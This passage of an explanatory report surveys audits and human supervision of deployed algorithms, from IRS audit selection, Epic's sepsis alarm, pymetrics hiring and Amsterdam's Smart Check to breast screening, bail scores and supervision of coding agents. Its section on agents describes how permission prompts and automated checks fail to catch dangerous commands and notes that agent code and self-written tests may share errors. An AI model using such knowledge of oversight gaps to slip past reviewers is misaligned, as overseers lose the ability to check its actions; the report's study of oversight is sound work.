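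Asking who chose the objective is worthwhile, but it might not have protected these patients. Costs are easy to measure and the data are plentiful, so an administrator could have written a plausible defence of using them. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem after the objective was fixed, by looking at patients' health. Requiring every audit to check the system against at least one outcome it does not predict would probably achieve more than adding another section to an impact assessment.

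### Which taxpayers the IRS audits

The choice of objective also affected whom the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, selected for audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014. The IRS does not collect data on race, so the researchers used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black.

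Gaps estimated from such probabilities can be too small or too large, so the researchers calculated a lower and an upper limit for the gap. In an invented example, half of all taxpayers live in area 1, where 80 per cent of people are Black, and half in area 2, where 20 per cent are. The tax agency audits 2 per cent of Black taxpayers and 1 per cent of others, plus an extra 0.3 per cent of everyone in area 1. The overall audit rates are then 2.1 per cent in area 1 and 1.2 per cent in area 2.

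The true racial gap in audit rates is 1.18 percentage points. Weighting each taxpayer by the probability of being Black gives a gap of 0.54 points, which is too small because each weighted group contains many people who belong to the other group. Dividing the difference between the areas' audit rates by the difference in their Black population shares (0.9/0.6) gives 1.5 points, which is too large because it attributes the extra audits in area 1 to race.

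The true disparity lies between the two limits if two conditions hold. First, Black taxpayers must be audited at least as often, on average, as other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. Second, within each racial group, average audit rates must not fall as that probability rises. Both conditions held up when Elzayn and colleagues tested them on taxpayers who had stated their race in other official records.

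The researchers found a gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and others of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, which is large given that the IRS audited only 0.54 per cent of taxpayers overall. It audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-income workers. The IRS audits these claimants more often than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. But even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others, and a gap remained when the researchers compared people who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

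To find out why, the researchers needed to know about errors on returns that the IRS had not chosen to audit, so they used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate other selection rules. A rule that targeted overclaimed credits selected Black claimants more often than others, but a rule that targeted the largest total underpayment selected them less often. The people who underpaid most had hidden business income, and most of them were not Black. Black claimants' returns seemed more likely to break the rules on claiming children, and a search for overclaimed credits picks up those errors.

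The IRS's objective was easier to defend than the health software's, since overclaimed credits are real errors. Congress and GAO had pressed the agency to audit more of these claimants, according to the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024). Targeting total underpayment would recover more money, but each audit would cost more.

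In a letter to the Senate, the IRS (2023) said internal work had confirmed the general findings. It promised to substantially reduce postal audits focused on certain tax credits. It had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and was piloting two other ways of selecting cases. A year later, the advisory subcommittee said it could not yet judge whether these measures would work.

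The subcommittee also could not verify the IRS's suggestion that dishonest tax preparers explained part of the gap. By the agency's estimates, Black people made up 20 per cent of claimants and 26 per cent of those who used high-risk preparers, so they were about 1.4 times as likely as other claimants to use one. Even if the IRS had audited only those preparers' clients, that difference would have produced a ratio of about 1.4, less than half the lowest estimate for claimants.

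### A sepsis alarm outside its maker's tests

A system can have the right objective and still perform much worse in a hospital than in its maker's tests. Epic's electronic health record software includes a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Wong and colleagues (2021) checked the model against nearly 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019.

The researchers measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but they found 63 per cent, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The alarm went off for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay.

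Much of the difference probably came from the tests' different criteria for success. Epic had built the model to predict sepsis at the moment clinicians recognised it. Wong and colleagues used a definition closer to that of US public health authorities, and they excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Such alerts may be accurate, but they cannot lead to earlier treatment.

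2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* describes a later study of about 77,000 adults at the same institution. The area under the curve was 62 per cent for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and lower for those made before treatment began. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggests that the model may pick up doctors' suspicions from the tests and treatments they order. An audit that compared only the model's highest score with the final diagnosis could miss this.

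Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Each hospital trains this version on its own patients, and the model uses an international definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated it on 227,091 hospital stays across four health systems and found areas under the curve of 82 to 92 per cent. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and staff still received many false alarms.

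The new version looks better, but its figures cannot be compared directly with the earlier 63 per cent because the studies used different definitions and methods. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from outside tests of the first version alone ranged from 47 to 83 per cent. A hospital therefore has little reason to rely on any single published figure until it has tested the alarm on its own patients. It would also need to know whether the alarm leads staff to treat patients sooner, which accuracy figures do not measure.

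### What a pooled result hides

The PDPC described the bias checks of the hiring company pymetrics but gave no results. Pymetrics later shared its data with independent researchers. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

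Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who played like those employees. The researchers treated "not recommended" as a rejection because employers received an average of 2,404 applications per position and were unlikely to look at those applicants again.

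Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Pymetrics therefore passed the four-fifths rule overall, as its own researchers had reported. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting it as a failure if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 failed. After a correction for the number of tests, 82 positions, or 10.6 per cent of the 772, still failed.

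Those positions received 26 per cent of applications from Black people, and 31 per cent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of positions failed, and these received 15 per cent of applications from Asian people. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-selected group in those positions, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

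Bana compares the pattern to a tool that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs (reported in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). Such offsetting biases can hide a problem. But only 0.5 per cent of positions failed for white applicants, so much of the effect may have come from dilution, with a minority of bad positions hidden among many better ones.

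The company had tried to remove bias from each model before deployment, and the games did not ask about race. The researchers do not yet know why the disparities arose (Stanford, 2026). About 60 per cent of applicants had no recorded race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected applicants and positions. That seems right, though the ratios could be higher or lower if people who withheld their race fared differently.

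The researchers could also track applicants across employers. Of those who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were rejected from all four. With an average rejection rate of 42 per cent, independent decisions would have produced about 3 per cent. Pymetrics reused applicants' game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant at several companies. In a simulation with 939 applicants and 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But applicants would have needed about 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected from all of them to 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

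These results do not show that the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well, because the researchers had no measure of their ability. They also did not know whom the employers hired. The disparities could justify an investigation under US law, but they do not prove that any employer broke it. The main practical lesson for auditors is that a tool like this one could have good ratios in New York's pooled audits every year.

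Averages can hide danger as well as bias. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the distance that a company's driverless cars have covered, 20 of them on freeways. The driverless cars have 40 on freeways, twice as many, but only 196 on other roads, 80 per cent fewer. Their total is 236, so the company can truthfully report 76 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

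The comparison would also leave out a car that drove into a closed construction zone without hurting anyone. A regulator deciding whether to allow freeway driving needs both separate freeway figures and a record of dangerous behaviour that caused no injuries.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, has the fullest public record of a system-level assessment. In January 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports requested the city's code, documents and data, and the city immediately agreed to disclose them. Lighthouse later analysed the results with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the background to those results.

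In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application for welfare and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model to do the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and avoid the discrimination of earlier Dutch systems, including the one behind the childcare benefits scandal.

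The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. It left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them, such as postcodes. It chose a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic affects the score. But more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

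The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. Its members persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 they called for an end to the experiment. They argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the experiment.

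It then had to decide what a fair result would be. The first model gave these results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and better on the fourth. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was a sensible choice for a system that can send an investigator to someone's home.

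Next, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred". Amsterdam's test is a partial exception, because it measured wrong flags on real applications before they could harm anyone.

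The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals.

The team tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones, and did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link the model could learn between an applicant's background and errors. The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups. In internal tests, it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

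Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already wrong less often than flags on Dutch applicants, and the correction widened that gap by removing more of the wrong flags on non-Dutch applicants. It also made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom the city had not included in its bias analysis. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results by nationality would not rule out discrimination against, for example, migrant women.

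Before the pilot, Amsterdam published an entry titled *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch Algorithm Register. It said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also said that one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. Staff received training and written instructions on automation bias. On paper, the city had covered nearly everything in GAO's five practices.

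The pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and processed nearly 1,600 live applications. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

The excess of flags is the easier problem to explain. Suppose a model flags 80 per cent of faulty applications and 30 per cent of sound ones. If half of all applications are faulty, as in the training data, 27 per cent of its flags are wrong. If only 7 per cent are faulty, 83 per cent of the same model's flags are wrong. Lighthouse points out that the city could have dealt with the excess by raising the score at which the model flagged an application.

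It is much harder to say why the bias reversed. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality once the mix of applicants changed. But the gap between men and women also reversed, and the city had not reweighted by sex. Investigators also decided which flags were wrong, so a change in their judgements could look like a change in the model.

Chance may also have played a part. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men and 18.3 per cent of the women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 13. These rates are invented, but they suggest that a pilot of this size could not establish whether the model was biased by sex. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing.

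The accounts also disagree on how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center's article says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register describes staff checking the applications that the model flagged. If they checked no others, the pilot had human supervision but no control group.

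In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to using caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, finds Amsterdam's decision to drop it difficult, because the old process has biases too. He has a point, but the city had no reason to keep a model that flagged more people without finding more errors. Its decision to stop measuring was harder to justify, because it could have kept checking its caseworkers' wrong flags with the methods it had built for Smart Check, at much lower cost.

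### Missing outcomes and closed data

Each of these audits depended on knowing what would have happened to people if the system had treated them differently. Applications that Smart Check did not flag normally got only an ordinary reading, so errors that only an investigation would uncover were not counted. Missed cases are easier to count in hospitals, which can check every patient's later records for sepsis whether or not the alarm sounded.

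The IRS's solution was its random audits, which made up about 2 per cent of audited returns for 2014. Other organisations could also investigate a small random sample of unflagged cases. This would burden the people investigated, most of whom will have done nothing wrong. A welfare office could reduce that burden by checking records it already holds before it contacts anyone.

Outsiders also depend on the organisation they are auditing for data. European privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving Lighthouse individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. Lighthouse saw no sign of manipulation, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Elzayn and colleagues included IRS and Treasury employees. They saw confidential details of how the IRS selects tax returns to audit but could not publish them in full.

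The researchers who studied pymetrics had a contract that let them publish unfavourable findings. The company could review a draft for 30 days and remove only confidential information. But the contract also required them to delete the data within 24 hours of the agreement's end, and their access ended on 31 December 2025. Anyone who wants to check the results against the data would now have to ask the company for a new copy.

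Organisations that refuse access seldom appear in this evidence. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias. In other investigations, Lighthouse fought for more than a year to obtain the kind of material that Amsterdam handed over immediately. Amsterdam's openness led to international coverage of its failure, which gives other organisations little encouragement to be as open.

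Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage vendors from sharing data voluntarily. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms. Such a rule would also help because researchers and journalists tend to investigate systems they already suspect, which can make failures look more common than they are. To estimate how common failures are, a regulator would have to choose systems for audit at random, as the IRS does with some tax returns.

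## Human supervision in everyday use

Audits of deployed systems count errors but seldom record how supervisors responded to them. Field trials and usage logs can provide some of this information because they cover people who supervise AI in their normal jobs, with real caseloads and managers. The strongest evidence comes from medicine, where hospitals eventually learn which patients were ill, so researchers can check whether supervisors' decisions were correct.

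### Breast screening in Sweden

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested using AI software to help decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard double reading without AI.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a procedure in which software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. On scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to read the scan before turning the marks on. They could see the risk score from the start, so even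 the first reading was not fully independent of the AI.

Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and any reader could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. Readers were instructed to recall women in the riskiest 1 per cent for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The software failed to analyse 342 scans, which went through standard reading instead.

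The table combines figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and from the final analysis in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues). Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
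|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether AI would increase interval cancers, which show what screening missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a reduction, but the trial established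 only that the rate did not rise by more than 20 per cent.

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than standard reading, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Because the groups were randomised, both should have started with about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably not have come to light within two years under standard reading. Some would have appeared after that, and those women may benefit from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm, and doctors call finding such cancers overdiagnosis.

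Overdiagnosis would also inflate the share of known cancers found at screening, shown in the last row of the table. If standard reading had found 50 more harmless tumours, its share would have risen from 74 to 77 per cent without helping anyone. It is reassuring that most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that AI did not increase detection of the least aggressive early tumours. But as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

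MASAI is good evidence that the whole procedure works, but it can't show how much the radiologists contributed, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. It also doesn't separate the effect of sorting the scans from that of the marks. The workload figure counts readings rather than hours, and the scans that still got two readings were the riskiest, so the time saved may be less than 44 per cent. The trial used one AI system and one make of scanner, and most of its 16 radiologists were experienced. It did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so a health service would have to check whether the procedure works equally well for different groups.

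Radiologists elsewhere in Sweden seem to have been wary of AI. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 54,991 women in which radiologists discussed every scan that either a colleague or the AI had flagged. They recalled 14.2 per cent of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6 per cent of those whom only the AI had flagged. Among the women they recalled, 3.4 per cent of the first group and 22 per cent of the second had cancer.

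Every 1,000 scans flagged by the AI led to about ten cancer diagnoses, compared with about five for every 1,000 flagged by a lone radiologist. The radiologists may have dismissed the AI's flags too readily, but the AI may also have flagged many scans that were clearly harmless. Only later diagnoses among the women whose flags were dismissed could settle the question. MASAI's instruction to recall the riskiest 1 per cent would at least have limited such dismissals.

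### Whether supervisors lose their skill

Bainbridge worried that people who supervise a machine would lose the skill they need to take over from it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect among endoscopists who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before they started using AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

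This observational study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed. If the later patients were healthier or the endoscopists were busier, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advises caution for this general reason. The endoscopists may also have still been able to spot adenomas but stopped looking as carefully. In that case, a reminder or a second look might help more than retraining.

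A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
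| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse without AI than it had at the start. However, the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, close to the drop that Budzyń and colleagues reported. Three of the inexperienced doctors did no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, and practice alone should have improved that group during the trial, which could hide a small loss of skill. The two studies also counted different growths. Together they leave the risk of skill loss unresolved, especially for people who use AI for many years.

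MASAI's design may have protected its radiologists' ability to read scans without AI. Before each session they rolled a die to decide whether to use AI, so they did about half their sessions unaided. They would lose this practice if a hospital adopted AI for every scan. The hospital could instead have them read old scans with known outcomes unaided, which would keep them in practice and measure their unaided detection rate without denying any patient the benefit of AI.

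### Judges and child welfare staff

Outside medicine, it is often harder to say which decision was right. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that estimates whether an arrested person will miss a court date or commit another crime if released. Judges received the score and a bail recommendation in randomly chosen cases and decided the others without them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* reports that the score made little overall difference to their decisions. Tentative evidence suggested that it made judges more lenient towards women and harsher towards men with high scores.

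Similar decisions could mean that the judges ignored the score or that it added little to what they already knew. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the same trial to examine the accuracy of the decisions. Nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it, but randomisation offers a way to address this problem.

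Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and judges release 700 in each without cash bail. Of those released, 140 offend in the group without the score and 120 in the group with it. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released, so judges with the score must have imposed bail on 20 more of them. Since judges imposed bail on 300 people in both groups, those with the score must also have imposed it on 20 fewer people who would not have offended. Using the score therefore prevented 40 errors, even though nobody knows which of the 300 would have offended.

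In the real data, the score did not make decisions about cash bail significantly more accurate, and following it automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judges. This is a counterexample to the laboratory results in which people worsened the results of an AI that was better than they were, but it comes from one county and one fairly simple score. "Accuracy" here means predicting misconduct, and a judge may reasonably decline to impose bail on someone who is likely to miss a hearing if losing her job would do greater harm.

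Child welfare provides a rare record of how people supervising a system respond to errors that researchers did not introduce. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible abuse or neglect use a score based on administrative records to help decide which families to investigate. A fault caused the system to miscalculate some of these scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

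The staff probably noticed the errors because they also knew what the caller had said, which the score did not take into account. This is encouraging, but the study compared the displayed scores with those the tool should have calculated. The tool predicts whether the authorities will later remove a child from home, so even a correctly calculated score reflects the agency's past decisions, and a decision closer to that score was not necessarily better for the child.

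*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined racial disparity in the same county. If the tool had decided alone, the share of Black children whose cases went to investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. When staff decided, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, staff said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for the tool's limitations.

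One objection to this comparison is that the county never intended the tool to decide alone. The comparison shows that staff did not simply pass on the tool's disparity, but it can't show that staff were fairer with the tool than without it. A smaller gap is also not always an improvement, because staff could narrow it either by sparing Black families needless investigations or by overlooking Black children who were in danger. Investigation rates alone do not distinguish the two.

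### Supervising software agents

A judge or a call screener makes one decision at a time, but a software agent may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise agents. The developers did much of this supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it and divided large jobs into small ones that they could test separately. They then reviewed the finished code, but rarely watched the agent while it worked.

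Developers found the agent's code hard to review because they had not written it themselves. If they asked the agent to fix a fault, it might also change something else, so they felt they had to check everything again. One developer read every line, but others assumed that the agent had followed its plan, that code which passed its tests was correct, or that a quick look would reveal any serious problem. Some trusted the agent most with the work they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

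These shortcuts can be sensible for a prototype that nobody will depend on. They are riskier when the agent also writes the tests, because its code and tests may share the same misunderstanding of the task. The interviews cannot establish how common each habit is, because they took place in mid-2025 and 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Usage logs cover many more people but contain less information about what they were thinking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of its coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action by default. New users let it run without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with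 5 per cent for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners approve each step (in the loop), while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong (on the loop). That is plausible, but users do not always interrupt because they have caught an error. In about a third of interruptions, they supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17 per cent they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The developers interviewed seldom watched closely, and some noticed trouble only because a job was taking unusually long.

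Permission requests were a weak check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of them. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

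An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers had caught only six of the commands it let through, so adding human approval would have raised the total to just 943 and still missed 110. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers.

There are good reasons not to take the 13.6 per cent as a general figure. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and a developer might be more careful with a company's database. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that can run for longer without stopping. The experiment compared how many dangerous commands each method caught, but not how often each blocked harmless ones. Still, the decline over a session fits the research on vigilance, and a real working day with hundreds of requests seems unlikely to make people more alert.

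Users were far more critical when the agent presented a plan, rejecting 39 per cent of plans. They may often have done so because they preferred another approach, not because the plan was dangerous. Still, with a plan the user considers one substantial question instead of answering dozens of small permission requests in the middle of other work. This fits the advice of IMDA, the Singapore regulator, to ask for human approval at chosen checkpoints.

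### When output outgrows reading time

Even a careful reviewer can read only a limited amount. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, or proposed changes to its code. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

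| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Median size of a change, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But the number of changes had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Suppose a reviewer used to spend 15 minutes on each of 40 changes a week, or ten hours. Reading 80 changes of the new, larger size at the same speed would take her about 35 hours.

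Reviewers did at least as much work as before. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number that received a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

The reversal rate may have stayed steady because the automated reviewers caught as many faults as people used to, or because the old human reviews caught few faults to begin with. Some faults may also remain undiscovered, since developers reverse a change only after they notice a problem. He and colleagues take the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they stress that reversals miss many defects and indicate little about how easy the code will be to maintain. Human review also spreads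 knowledge of the code among colleagues, which a count of reversed changes does not measure.

Public code shows a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and this share held steady. The review rate for changes with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific people may account for it.

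Among contributors whom the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30 per cent. Their work was therefore already reviewed less than that of others. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change, including those with no sign of AI. This suggests that the extra volume may be drawing attention away from human work too. In a different sample of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of accepted changes made by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little previous involvement in the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

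When people cannot read everything, "reviewed" may mean that someone studied the change, glanced at it, or relied on a test or another model. An organisation that records all of these as approvals cannot tell how much supervision it has. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without a person, and tracking which code people no longer read. Automated reviewers can do some of the work, but they also need supervision. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

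### Information, time, authority and feedback

The supervisors who did well in these cases had a source of information besides the system's output. MASAI's radiologists looked at the scan before they saw the AI's marks, the judges in Dane County heard from lawyers, and Allegheny's staff knew what the caller had said. A developer who reads an agent's summary of code it wrote in a programming language she does not know has no such source.

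MASAI also freed up time for its supervisors by removing the second reading from about nine-tenths of scans and keeping it for the riskiest. The software company increased its output first and left reviewers to handle the extra work. Both ended up with less human review per case, but MASAI's researchers had chosen in advance where to reduce it and set a limit on the harm they would accept.

A supervisor's authority to override a system depends on the consequences of doing so as well as on the rules. Allegheny's staff departed from the score even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval. A reviewer at the software company could reject a change, but every rejection lowered the figure the company used to measure its success. A company that wants careful review should probably not judge its engineers only by how many changes they complete.

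Feedback was essential to learning whether any of these arrangements worked, though Sterz and colleagues do not list it among their conditions for effective supervision. In Sweden, biopsies and the cancer registry eventually revealed both false alarms and missed cancers. Software companies learn about faults that cause visible trouble, courts learn only how the people they release behave, and a child welfare agency may never find out what happened to a child whose case it closed. Where feedback is this poor, supervisors can repeat the same mistake for years without anyone noticing.

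No study here varied these four conditions separately, and the tasks and AI systems also differed, so the comparison cannot show which condition matters most. A hospital could test one of them cheaply by randomly showing radiologists the risk score either before or after their first reading, then comparing how many cancers they find and how many women they recall unnecessarily.

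## Who was held responsible when systems failed

Faults that go unnoticed for years often come to light in a lawsuit or public inquiry. Courts and commissions can compel people to testify and hand over documents, which few auditors can do. Their findings therefore help show whether test reports, logs and named supervisors were enough to establish who was responsible after a system harmed people.

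### Blaming nobody, or the wrong person

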